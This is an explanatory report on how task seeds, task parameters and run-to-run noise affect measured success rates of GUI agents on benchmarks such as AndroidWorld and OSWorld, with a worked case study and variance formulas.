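# Random seeds and task parameters in tests of GUI agents: how they change measured success and how to sweep them

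## What seeds and task parameters are in a GUI agent test

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates a computer or phone through its graphical user interface. It reads the screen, then clicks, taps, scrolls and types to carry out an instruction such as "turn on WiFi". Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test tasks. The main result is nearly always the success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completed.

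Many benchmarks store tasks as templates with blanks, such as "delete the file {name} from {folder}", and a program fills the blanks when the test starts. The task parameters are the values that fill the blanks and shape the starting state of the device. A template with one set of parameters filled in is a task instance. The task seed is the number that determines which parameters the random generator draws, so that a second laboratory can draw the same ones. A run is one attempt by an agent at one instance, and it ends in success or failure.

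A test also needs a way to decide whether the agent succeeded. Older tests compared each of the agent's actions with a recorded human demonstration, which penalises an agent for taking a different but valid route. The alternative is to let the agent finish and then inspect the device. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) does this on a phone, with 116 task templates in 20 real Android apps. Its checks read files, app databases and system settings, or the screen contents where inspecting the system is impractical. The best agent in that paper completed 30.6% of the tasks. Midscene, a tool for automating user interfaces, later reached 93.1% with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in its developers' own test, after they had patched some of the benchmark's set-up code and checks.

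### How AndroidWorld makes a task

The text-message task is a good example to follow from start to finish because it is simple. Its template is "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}".

The program first seeds a random number generator and draws a phone number and a message text, which it keeps for the check at the end. Then it prepares the phone, an emulated Pixel 6 running Android 13 with fixed versions of every app. It sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, so that "tomorrow" means the same day in every run. It also empties the phone's SMS database. Otherwise, a leftover message with the right number and text could pass the check before the agent had done anything.

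Next the program fills the two blanks and gives the finished sentence to the agent. The agent receives a screenshot and a list of the elements on the screen, picks an action, looks at the new screen, and repeats this until it declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. The limit is typically about twice as many steps as a human needed. After the agent stops, the check opens the message database and looks for a sent message with the drawn number and text. Finally, the teardown code empties the database again for the next task.

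Other templates need a more elaborate starting state. For the file-deletion task, the program creates the file that the agent must delete and some distractor files that it must leave alone. One calendar template asks which events the user has on a given date. The program adds unrelated events to the calendar, but never on that date, because they would change the correct answer.

So the parameters enter in up to three places: the instruction, the starting state and the check. This is why, as Rawles and colleagues point out, parameterising a task takes far more work than randomising its wording. The checking code has to be correct for every value the generator might draw, and sometimes it isn't. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on a phone agent that learns from experience, warns that rigid checks can fail an agent that took a valid alternative route. Midscene's developers had to loosen the check on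 merged notes to accept a file extension that the note-taking app can add by itself.

Some templates, such as "Record an audio clip using Audio Recorder app and save it", have no blanks to fill, so the seed changes almost nothing in the task.

### The settings that control the seed

AndroidWorld's run script has three settings that matter here.

`task_random_seed` is the master seed. Its default is 30, the value Rawles and colleagues used for their main results. For each instance, the code joins the master seed, the template's name and the instance's index into one string, hashes the string, and seeds the generator with the result. One master seed therefore produces 116 unrelated draws, so seed 30 can give easier parameters for text messages and harder ones for expenses. Running only a few of the templates gives them the same parameters as running the full suite.

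`n_task_combinations` sets how many instances the script makes from each template. The default is one. The README for Google Research's *AndroidWorld* (2024) gives the SMS task as an example, where each combination is another pairing of phone number and message.

`fixed_task_seed` makes every combination use the same draw. With 20 combinations and this setting off, the agent has to send 20 different messages to 20 different numbers. With it on, the agent has to send the same message to the same number 20 times. These experiments measure different things, even though they look alike in a log file.

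A seed reproduces the same parameters only while the generating code stays the same. If a later version of the benchmark adds one name to a list, seed 30 may draw a different name, so saving the drawn parameters themselves is safer.

### Four kinds of randomness

In GUI agent testing, people use "seed" and "randomness" for at least four things, so a sentence like "we averaged over three seeds" can mean any of them.

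The task seed picks the problem. It has no influence on what the agent then does with that problem.

The model inside the agent has its own randomness. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually samples from those probabilities, so the same screen can lead to a tap in one run and a scroll in the next. A temperature of 0 makes the software take the most probable piece each time, which reduces the variation but doesn't reliably remove it. Rawles and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for their main results and still saw outcomes differ between runs with identical task parameters. Some model providers also accept a sampling seed, which is separate from the task seed.

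The device also causes variation that the task seed does not control. Android redraws the screen on its own schedule, so a screenshot taken too early shows the page as it was before the tap. AndroidWorld has an option that waits until the screen seems to have settled. Midscene's list of stability fixes includes other faults. In the drawing task, colours could be unstable in the final image. After browser tasks, the text "Success!" could be missing from the first reading of the accessibility tree (the structured description of the screen that Android keeps for screen readers). The expense app sometimes had not yet created its database tables when the benchmark tried to write test data into them, which affected nine templates.

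The training seed is used before the test, when developers train the model. It sets things like the initial weights and the order of the data, so a different training seed produces a different agent. When papers on reinforcement learning report results over several seeds, these are often training seeds.

Run-to-run noise is the difference in outcome between runs of the same agent on the same task instance. It comes from both the model's sampling and the device's timing. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "action stochasticity" from "environmental variability". Their second term covers deliberate changes to the task parameters, the app's data, its appearance and its starting screen, but not slow rendering. They add that their own benchmark, DigiWorld, is deterministic apart from the agent's sampling once an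 evaluator switches all those changes off. That may well be true of DigiWorld, whose apps they built themselves, but Midscene's list suggests that it is too optimistic to expect the same of an emulator running ordinary apps.

*STAMP* (2026), which generates whole virtual apps to train phone agents, uses "seed" in another sense. Its "platform seed" sets the style of the app, and its "task seed" sets the pattern of steps in the task. Those seeds seem to work as specifications for a generator, and "task seed" never has that meaning in this report.

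### What a fixed-seed score estimates

θ denotes the parameters of a template, and D denotes the distribution from which the generator draws them. In the text-message task, θ consists of a number and a message. The instance success probability, p(θ), is the chance that the agent succeeds in one run on the instance with parameters θ. Since θ is fixed, the outcome varies only because of run-to-run noise.

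A fixed seed picks a single value, say θ₀. If an evaluator runs the agent 100 times on that instance, the fraction of successes estimates p(θ₀), and more runs sharpen the estimate. The quantity that people usually want is

μ = E[p(θ)], with θ drawn from D,

which is the average of p over everything that the generator could have drawn. No number of runs at θ₀ will find it.

Suppose an agent sends short messages correctly 95% of the time and long ones 35% of the time, and the generator draws each kind half the time. Then μ is 0.65. A fixed seed draws either a short message or a long one, so the measured rate approaches 0.95 or 0.35, and more runs narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. D'Oro and colleagues likewise say of their own protocol that repeated runs on one configuration give a tight interval for that configuration, but performance across the range of realistic conditions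 is what matters.

Averaging over a suite of 116 templates partly cancels the lucky and unlucky draws, but AndroidWorld still reports success rates from 26.3% to 33.2% for one agent over three seeds.

An evaluator estimates μ with a sweep, which runs a template over many parameter values, either drawn at random or chosen systematically. Only random draws from D estimate μ directly. A systematic sweep that uses half its runs on rare, difficult values will give a lower average unless the evaluator reweights the results.

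One can reasonably object to using μ as the target at all, because D is whatever the benchmark's programmers wrote, and real users may send far more short messages than the generator does. μ is also an average, so it hides how success varies across messages. A second agent that succeeds 65% of the time on every message has the same μ as the first one. Two other measures distinguish these agents. For k independent runs on one instance, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k is the chance that all of them succeed, p^k. With k = 3 and averaging over short and long messages, the first agent has a pass@3 of 0.86 and a pass^3 of 0.45, while the second has 0.96 and 0.27. Since the second agent is better on pass@3 but worse on pass^3, neither measure can replace the success rate, and both depend on how p varies with θ.

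Besides the task parameters, a test can vary the app's data, appearance and starting screen. These, together with the task instance, make up a configuration. AndroidWorld varies the parameters and the app records created from them, but does not systematically vary the appearance. For benchmarks that vary more than this, the same notation works if θ stands for the whole configuration.

### How many instances benchmarks offer

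Parameterised interface tasks go back to MiniWoB++, a set of small synthetic web pages with adjustable tasks that grew out of work by Shi and colleagues in 2017 and Liu and colleagues in 2018. JavaScript in each page sets the task details and detects success, which makes it easy to generate unlimited variations. Real apps don't include such code, so AndroidWorld sets up tasks and checks success by writing to and reading from the apps' own storage. Rawles and colleagues also ported 92 of the MiniWoB++ tasks to Android.

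Their paper includes a count of templates and of the average number of instances per template across benchmarks. A selection:

| Benchmark | What the agent operates | Templates | Instances per template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniWoB++ | synthetic web pages | 114 | unlimited |
| AndroidWorld | Android apps | 116 | unlimited |
| WorkArena | enterprise web software | 29 | 622.4 |
| Mobile-Env | one Android app | 13 | 11.5 |
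| WebArena | simulated websites | 241 | 3.3 |
| VisualWebArena | simulated websites, with visual tasks | 314 | 2.9 |
| OSWorld | desktop apps | 369 | 1 |

OSWorld is a static benchmark. Each of its 369 tasks has fixed parameters, one starting snapshot, one goal and one checking script, so it has no task seed to change and can't be used to estimate μ. WebArena has about three instances per template, enough only for a rough check of whether a template's wording or values matter. DigiWorld, the newer benchmark from D'Oro and colleagues, has 387 templates and over 4,300 task instances, about 11 per template. Combining these with different data, colour themes and starting screens gives more than 3.2 million configurations.

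The table shows what a benchmark can generate, but evaluations may run far less of it. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) generated one instance of each AndroidWorld template, at seed index 0, and evaluated each agent three times. All three evaluations estimate p at the same 116 values of θ, so AndroidWorld used this way is as static as OSWorld. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), which compares screen-based agents with agents that use command-line tools, ran AndroidWorld with seeds 7, 30 and 1234 and reported the mean and standard deviation across them. This gives three draws per template, which is still a small sample.

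## How a fixed seed made an agent look incapable: the AndroidWorld experiment

Rawles and colleagues, who developed AndroidWorld, ran into the fixed-seed problem with their own agent. On two of the five tasks they examined closely, the agent failed 20 times out of 20 when the parameters stayed the same, but succeeded fairly often when the parameters varied between runs. They attributed the failures to "bad luck" with the seed and traced them to two specific obstacles on the screen.

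The agent was M3A, the Multimodal Autonomous Agent for Android. At each step, M3A prompts a language model to choose one action and give a reason for it. It then gives the model the contents of the screen from before and after the action, and prompts it to summarize briefly what happened and whether the action worked. M3A keeps these summaries for later steps, but not the earlier screens. The best-scoring version used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and a text list of the elements on the screen, without screenshots.

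### The whole suite on several seeds

Besides the main run on seed 30, Rawles and colleagues ran M3A through the full suite with three seeds and, separately, on a Pixel 5 instead of the usual Pixel 6.

| Evaluation of M3A | Success rate | Points out of 116 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main result, seed 30 | 30.6% | 35.5 |
| Three-seed test, first score | 27.6% | 32 |
| Three-seed test, second score | 26.3% | 30.5 |
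| Three-seed test, third score | 33.2% | 38.5 |
| Pixel 5 | 28.4% | 33 |

The half points come from two-part tasks. For instance, an agent that turns on WiFi but fails to open the requested app gets half credit.

The best of the three seeds beat the worst by 6.9 percentage points, or eight tasks. Chance alone would produce a spread of about this size, so the gap need not be an effect of the parameters. If the agent had an independent 29% chance of success on each of the 116 tasks, the standard error of the suite's score would be √(0.29 × 0.71 / 116), or about 4.2 points. The three scores have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points.

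The coin-flip figure is probably too high for run-to-run noise, because M3A could do some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and such tasks add little noise. If it had a 90% chance of success on a quarter of the tasks and an 8% chance on the rest, the standard error would be about 2.6 points. The observed standard deviation of 3.7 points comes from only three scores, which is too few to rule out 2.6. If scores are roughly normally distributed, it is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 2 to 23 points.

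Running more seeds would narrow that range but wouldn't settle the question, because each new seed both changes the parameters and adds fresh noise. The experiment lacks a control, which would be several runs of the full suite on one seed. If those scores also varied by 3.7 points, noise alone would explain the variation across seeds.

The Pixel 5 score is 2.2 points below the headline score. That gap amounts to two and a half tasks and is well within the noise, so there is no sign that changing the phone mattered. But the change was mild, since both phones have screens 1080 pixels wide and most menus look nearly the same on them. A tablet or a much larger font would have been a harder test.

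These numbers also make some of the paper's other comparisons look less reliable. The version of M3A that used screenshots scored 25.4% on seed 30, 5.2 points below the text-only version. Rawles and colleagues suggest that the annotated screenshots add little because Android apps already describe their elements well in text. That may be right, but the gap is smaller than the text-only version's own range over three seeds. The human score of 80.0% has a similar weakness, since it comes from two software engineers who attempted each of their assigned tasks once.

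### Five tasks, 20 runs each

The case for a parameter effect therefore rests on a second experiment, which does have a control. Rawles and colleagues took five tasks and ran the text-only M3A on each of them 20 times with the same parameters and 20 times with different ones. The tasks were:

- adding an expense to an expense tracker
- editing a note in Markor, a note-taking app
- deleting a file
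- deleting all calendar events on a given day of the week
- counting how many activities of one kind a sports tracker had recorded that week

In the notation of the previous section, the 20 runs with the same parameters estimate p(θ₀), the chance of success on one instance, and the 20 runs with different parameters estimate μ, the average over the template. If parameters don't matter for a task, the two groups should have about the same success rate.

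The experiment used only five tasks to save time. The text-only M3A took 2.5 minutes per task on average, so 200 runs would take a little over eight hours. Running all 116 templates the same way would have taken about eight days on one emulator.

With the parameters fixed, M3A failed every attempt to add the expense or edit the note, and it rarely succeeded at either deletion task. In the file task, it often went wrong before running out of steps.

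With different parameters, M3A solved tasks it had appeared unable to do. The differences were statistically significant at the 5% level for adding an expense and editing a note, but not for the other three tasks. The paper shows the success rates only in a chart, but M3A had no successes on those two tasks with the fixed seed. By Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, a group of 20 runs needs at least five successes to differ significantly from a group of 20 with none. So M3A probably succeeded in about a quarter or more of the runs on each of the two tasks once the parameters varied.

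If parameters had no effect on any of the tasks, five comparisons would produce at least one "significant" result about 23% of the time, but two or more only about 2% of the time. That is decent evidence that parameters did have an effect, and the explanations in the next two subsections make it considerably stronger.

However, the higher variance among the runs with different seeds, which the paper notes in the chart's caption, adds no evidence beyond the difference between the averages. For an outcome that is either success or failure, the variance is m(1 − m), where m is the average, so a group with no successes has zero variance and a group with a few successes necessarily has more. An agent with a 30% chance of success on every expense would show the same variance as one that always succeeds on 30% of the expenses and never on the others.

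### A category beyond the edge of the screen

The expense template gives the agent a name, an amount, a category and a note to enter into a form. The form has a row of category buttons that is wider than the screen. When the seed draws "Housing" or "Social", the right button is already visible and M3A can complete the task. When the seed draws "Food" or "Other", the agent has to swipe the row sideways to reach the button. M3A never discovered this, so it consistently failed on those categories.

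M3A could scroll left and right, and it scrolled to look for information elsewhere in the benchmark, but it didn't recognise that this row continued. Working from text may have made that harder to notice, because the list of elements leaves out any button beyond the edge of the screen. A screenshot might show a button cut in half by the edge, which is how a person usually realises that there is more to see.

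The step limit adds to the difficulty. M3A had 12 steps for this task and needs at least eight even when the category is visible: open the app, tap the plus button, enter the name, amount and note, choose the category, save, and declare the task finished. The limit is set per template, so an expense with a hidden category gets no extra steps.

A later agent's run shows how quickly an agent can use up those spare steps. *Android World Task*, a step-by-step trace published by the AI company H Company, records an agent entering a therapy expense under "Health Care". The agent knew to swipe the row, but three swipes did not reveal the button. It noted that the row was not scrolling, tapped "Food" hoping to open a menu, and then swiped a fourth time, which revealed "Health Care". The fourth swipe was almost a tenth of the screen higher than the others, so the first three may have missed the row.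 The agent succeeded after 17 steps. Under M3A's limit of 12, it would have run out one step before tapping the right category. So a hidden category can cause failures even in an agent that has the skill M3A lacked.

### Three different edits in one template

In the note template, the seed determines both the operation and the text. The agent may have to add text at the top of the note, add text at the bottom, or replace what is there. To replace the text, it has to long-press, select the old text, delete it and type the new text. Adding text at the top takes fewer steps, and Rawles and colleagues use this difference to explain both the zeros under a fixed seed and the mixed results under different seeds.

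M3A can also fail at adding a header. In a separate example from the paper's error analysis, the agent had to put new text above the existing text of a note. It tapped the middle of the text field, which placed the cursor after the existing text, so the new text went at the bottom. That mistake would have been harmless if the seed had selected a task that required text at the bottom. The three operations therefore probably differ in difficulty by more than the number of gestures suggests, with adding a footer the easiest.

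AndroidWorld also has separate templates for two of these operations. One always asks the agent to add a header, and the other always asks it to change a note's content. Both have the same 12-step limit as the mixed template. The programmers therefore decide whether an operation counts as a task or as a parameter of a task. Separate tasks get separate rows in the results table, so someone who saw M3A fail at changing a note's content would not conclude that it couldn't add a header. The mixed template puts both operations in one row, and with a fixed seed that row shows only the result for the operation the seed selected.

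### What 20 failures support

Twenty failures in 20 runs are nearly conclusive about a single task instance. The 95% Wilson interval, which puts a range around a measured proportion, goes from 0 to 16%. That range applies only to p(θ₀), the success rate on the instance θ₀. If θ₀ is an expense in the "Food" category, the result indicates that M3A will seldom or never enter that expense correctly.

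The 20 failures are very weak evidence about expenses in general, because every run used the same expense. Suppose M3A could handle 95% of the expenses the generator can produce. One seed in 20 would still produce an expense it couldn't handle, and an evaluator using that seed would see 20 failures out of 20. At the usual 5% significance level, the result is therefore compatible with any success rate on the template from zero to about 95%.

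If the evaluator draws new parameters for each run and the agent still fails all 20 times, the interval of 0 to 16% does apply to μ. The number of runs and the arithmetic are the same as before. The main practical lesson of the experiment is that an evaluator who can run a task only 20 times, and wants to know about the task as a whole, should draw new parameters for each run.

Rawles and colleagues could recognise the zeros as bad luck only because they had the second group of runs for comparison. With the first group alone, they couldn't have told whether the agent was unable to add expenses or unable to swipe a row of buttons.

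### Lucky seeds

A fixed seed can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Suppose the category is visible for 40% of the expenses the generator draws, and an agent always succeeds on those and never on the others. If the evaluator runs the task 20 times with one fixed seed, there is a 40% chance that all 20 runs succeed. The Wilson interval then goes from 84% to 100%, and the agent looks ready for use even though it would fail on 60% of expenses.

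Lucky seeds also hide differences between agents. An agent that can swipe the row and one that can't would both succeed on a "Housing" expense.

The five-task experiment contains no significant example of a lucky seed, but there was little chance of finding one. With the parameters fixed, M3A scored zero on two of the tasks and close to zero on the two deletion tasks, so only the counting task could have shown a score inflated by the seed. Evaluators are also less likely to notice a lucky seed than an unlucky one, because people check the logs when an agent scores zero on a simple task, but few investigate a score of 100%.

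M3A's headline score of 30.6% on the full suite is 1.6 points above the average of the three other scores, so the three-seed test gives no reason to think that score is badly wrong. Conclusions about what the agent can do are riskier when they are drawn from the results of individual tasks, or of one app with a handful of templates.

### How far the result extends

Two affected tasks out of five give a poor estimate of how common the problem is. Rawles and colleagues call their five tasks representative of the benchmark, but even if they had picked them at random, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of affected templates would run from 12% to 77%. Templates without parameters can't be affected in this way. The three tasks without significant differences may still have real ones. With 20 runs per group, a difference between 5% success under fixed parameters and 25% under varied ones would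 usually not be statistically significant.

The paper does not report the seed that produced the zeros, so other laboratories can't rerun the same two instances. They could still check the causes by running the expense task separately on visible and hidden categories. A parameter effect with a known mechanism is much easier to test than a difference between two averages, and if anything, I would expect this test to show a larger difference than the original one did.

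The experiment also covers only one agent, built on a model from 2023. The agent that Midscene tested completes most of the suite, and H Company's agent handled the row of categories where M3A failed. The two obstacles in this study may therefore be out of date, and a newer agent would need its own test to show which parameters matter for it.

### The failure was real

The zeros reflected real failures. M3A could not enter a "Food" expense, so someone who used it to log groceries would have seen it fail every time, while someone who used it only to log rent might never have seen a problem. For either user, the result for the category they log would be a better guide than an average over all categories.

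Describing the failure too broadly can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Twenty failures on a "Food" expense fit both "M3A can't add expenses" and "M3A doesn't look for categories beyond the edge of the screen." A developer who accepts the first description might rework how the agent fills in forms, which already worked. One who accepts the second might only need to add a line to the agent's instructions about swiping rows of buttons, which could also help in other apps with similar rows.

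Rawles and colleagues took the successes under some seeds as a sign that the agent could improve through reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to success more likely. An agent that trains only on an instance it always fails has no successes to learn from. With varied parameters, M3A would at least succeed when the category was visible, and would practise the rest of the form. Training still couldn't reinforce the sideways swipe until M3A found it by chance at least once, which never happened in these tests.

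## Telling parameter effects from run-to-run noise

When a GUI agent succeeds on some runs of a template and fails on others, it may handle only certain parameters, or it may be inconsistent on all of them. Both can produce the same success rate. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to run the agent more than once on each of several task instances.

### Splitting the variance of one outcome

Let Y be the outcome of one run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, on an instance whose parameters θ come from the generator at random. The variance of Y has two parts:

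Var(Y) = E[p(θ)(1 − p(θ))] + Var(p(θ))

The first part, run-to-run noise, is the average over instances of p(1 − p), the variance of the outcome on an instance with success probability p. This variance is largest at p = 0.5 and zero if the agent always or never succeeds. The second part, the parameter effect, measures how much p varies between instances.

The total variance is always μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. The agent in the earlier example sends short messages correctly 95% of the time and long ones 35% of the time, so its μ is 0.65 and its total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The noise is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.35 × 0.65, which is 0.1375. The parameter effect is 0.3² = 0.09, because the success rate for each kind of message is 0.3 away from the average. For an agent that succeeds 65% of the time on every message, the total variance is also 0.2275, but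 all of it is noise.

If an evaluator ran each agent once on a thousand different messages, each agent would succeed about 650 times. The evaluator could still tell the agents apart by sorting the runs by message length, but only after guessing that length matters. Running each message several times reveals a parameter effect without such a guess.

Dividing the parameter effect by the total gives the correlation between two runs on the same instance. This correlation is 0.40 for the first agent and 0 for the second. At a correlation of 1, every rerun of an instance gives the same result as the first run.

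### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the evaluator draws several instances and runs the agent several times on each. (The name fits best with two agents, when both attempt every instance.) If an instance has c successes in n runs, an unbiased estimate of its noise is

c(n − c) / (n(n − 1)).

The average of this over instances estimates the first part of the variance. To estimate the second part, the evaluator takes the sample variance of the success rates c/n across instances and subtracts the first estimate divided by n, because run-to-run noise makes the measured rates differ between instances even when the true probabilities are equal.

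Here are two invented agents, each with 25 successes in 50 runs:

| Agent | Successes out of 5 on each of 10 instances | Noise | Parameter effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5, 5, 5, 4, 5, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Second | 1, 2, 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0.26 | −0.005, so about zero |

The second agent's success rates run from 20% to 80%, and it would be easy to conclude that some instances are much harder for it than others. But fair coins would produce about the same spread in groups of five tosses. (The two estimates don't add up to exactly 0.25 because ten instances are a small sample.)

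Two runs per instance are the minimum. In that case the noise is half the share of instances on which the two runs disagree.

In the AndroidWorld experiment, Rawles and colleagues repeated only one instance of each task, so their repeats measure the noise on that instance, not across the instances a task template can generate.

### pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators more often summarise repeated runs with pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k (k successes in k runs), averaged over the instances in a suite. With c successes in n runs on an instance, the usual estimates are

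pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and four of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the success rate of 0.8 gives 0.51 instead. That shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, and the matching shortcut for pass@k underestimates it.

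The variance split follows from pass@k and pass^k, which both equal μ when k is 1. The noise is pass@2 minus pass@1, and the variance of p is pass^2 minus μ². The share of instances with mixed results over three runs is on average three times the noise, because 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p).

These formulas let readers compare studies that report their repeated runs differently. Most of these studies use OSWorld, where every task has a single set of parameters, so their variance of p is the variance between tasks. It can't measure a parameter effect within a template.

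### How often desktop agents contradict themselves

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran several agents repeatedly on OSWorld. One was GPT-5 in Agent S3, a framework that passes screenshots to a model and turns its replies into clicks and keystrokes. Over ten runs, this agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% every time (pass^10). It therefore never solved about 22% of the tasks, and it solved about 42% in some runs but not others. For tasks in that last group, a single run is weak evidence of what the agent can do.

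Vague instructions caused some of the failures. One task asks for a note reading "APP" on a slide, and the agent added a comment, whereas the check looked for speaker notes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what each check requires. Three-run results improved for all three of the stronger models:

| Model | pass^1, original → rewritten | pass^3, original → rewritten |
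| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.576 → 0.681 | 0.454 → 0.576 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 → 0.731 | 0.612 → 0.673 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.508 → 0.555 | 0.357 → 0.382 |

Much of this improvement is a higher success rate, although Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count it as an improvement in reliability. If every run of a task had the same outcome, pass^1 and pass^3 would be equal, so the gap between them is a rough measure of noise. With the rewritten instructions, the gap shrank from 12.2 to 10.5 percentage points for GPT-5 and from 9.0 to 5.8 for Claude, but grew from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi. The clearer instructions mainly helped the agents do what the check required.

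### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Even at temperature 0, rounding errors can change which token is most probable, and these errors depend on the other requests the server is processing. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this source of variation too, by using batch-invariant inference, in which other requests don't affect the result. They tested three smaller models this way, first with temperature 0 alone and then also with a fixed plan. The model wrote this plan once, from the instruction and the first screenshot, and received it in every run.

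| Model | Normal sampling | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 and fixed plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.329 / 0.222 | 0.293 / 0.166 | 0.313 / 0.219 |
| OpenCUA | 0.226 / 0.125 | 0.259 / 0.180 | 0.262 / 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.253 / 0.152 | 0.290 / 0.205 | 0.264 / 0.169 |

Each cell shows pass^1, then pass^3. Temperature 0 helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS and hurt Qwen, and all three changes were statistically significant. The fixed plan brought Qwen back to about where it started, added almost nothing for OpenCUA, and undid most of UI-TARS's gain.

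A large gap between pass^1 and pass^3 remains at temperature 0 for all three models. The gap narrowed from 10.1 to 7.9 points for OpenCUA and from 10.1 to 8.5 for UI-TARS, but widened from 10.7 to 12.7 for Qwen. If the same screenshots and instructions now lead to the same actions, the remaining differences between runs must start with differences in the screenshots.

*GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how repeated runs of the same task diverge. Its system compares such runs to improve the software around a GUI model. Even when a virtual machine restarts from the same snapshot, the first screenshot can differ in the clock, notifications, cursor animation or font smoothing. Later, a window may load slightly more slowly, keyboard focus may be in a different place, or an unrelated dialog may appear. A click at the same coordinates can then have a different effect. The agent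 chooses its next action from the new screenshot, so one small difference can lead to a different series of actions. In one example, two runs share their first four steps, diverge at the fifth, and end with opposite scores.

Yang and colleagues ran six models three times on 361 OSWorld tasks. Depending on the model, between 11.8% and 20.4% of the tasks got a zero score in at least one run and a positive score in another. These "flip rates" don't isolate the effect of the screen, because some of the models were also sampling (GPT-5, for example, has to run at temperature 1). The temperature-0 test is better evidence that the screen alone can change the outcome.

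The amount of noise also depends on the test set-up. In the *GUI-HARVEST* runs, GPT-5 with Agent S3 flipped between success and failure on 12.4% of the tasks. In the other study, the same combination had a pass^1 of 0.576 and a pass^3 of 0.454, so at least 18% of the tasks must have had mixed results. *GUI-HARVEST* stopped each run after 15 steps, which may explain part of the difference because long tasks then fail every time. An evaluator therefore can't rely on another paper's noise estimate, even for the same model.

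### Consistency and robustness

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish consistency from robustness, which is similar to distinguishing noise from parameter effects. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions, and robust if it keeps performing well when the conditions change.

Their score for the consistency of outcomes is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the agent's success rate on a task. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the score equals 1 minus four times the noise. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score of 1, so the score is only informative alongside a success rate. The score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. A task that the agent completes half the time should score 0, but with three runs it scores 1/3 on average.

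Robustness to changes in the environment is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues use changes that leave the meaning of the task intact, such as a different date format or reordered data fields, but task parameters often change the task itself. Deleting nine files is more work than deleting two, so an agent that fails more often on nine may do so because the task is harder, not because the agent lacks robustness.

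Cosmetic changes to the screen are a clearer test of robustness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made two altered versions of the OSWorld desktop. Both had a different cursor size, dock position, icon theme and time zone, and one also had a different wallpaper. None of this affects what the agent has to do. They compared three runs on the normal desktop with a set of three runs, one on the normal desktop and one on each altered version. Claude's pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557, a statistically significant drop of about 20 of the 361 tasks. GPT-5's fell from 0.454 to 0.416, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi's hardly changed.

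The comparison probably understates the effect, because one run in each altered set used the normal desktop. Claude's average success rate was 0.702 on the normal desktop and 0.675 in the mixed set. If the normal run in that set was typical, the two altered desktops averaged about 0.66, which would give a robustness score of about 0.94. This score can hide larger changes on individual tasks, because it compares two averages, so tasks that the agent gains cancel out tasks that it loses. For example, an agent that started failing 50 tasks and completing 50 others would still get a perfect robustness score.

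### GPT-6 Astra: an agent that repeats itself

Newer agents can be much less noisy. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a standard set-up for measuring the speed of computer-use agents and checked its stability by running GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. The agent scored 90.8 ± 1.8% with partial credit and fully completed the task in 87.2% of attempts. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none.

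The ± 1.8 is the standard deviation across the five runs, and it comes from a single run that scored 87.6% while the other four scored 91.6%. That difference is exactly two tasks, so both of the agent's inconsistent failures happened in the same run.

The next table compares these results with those of Yang and colleagues. The last column is noise as a share of total variance, and it is approximate because some success rates include partial credit.

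| Agent | Success rate | Tasks with mixed results over three runs | Noise as a share of total variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.5% | 16.6% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.6% | 20.4% | 29% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 30.7% | 11.8% | 18% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 37.7% | 15.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% | 12.4% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.5% | 12.7% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 87.2% | 2.4% | 7% |

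Astra's figures come from 50 tasks instead of 361, and only two of the 50 had mixed results, so its 7% is a rough estimate. A high success rate also leaves less room for mixed results. Even so, noise makes up a smaller share of total variance for Astra than for any other agent in the table.

### What the seed changed in that test

Aggarwal and colleagues describe the five runs as five seeds and write that "only the task seed changes" between them. Whatever the seed controlled, the agent faced the same 50 instances in every run, because OSWorld tasks have fixed parameters and every task in this set-up starts from the state that the benchmark specifies. In the terms used here, this was a test with five reruns and no change of task seed, though someone used to AndroidWorld would take the quoted phrase to mean five different sets of parameters.

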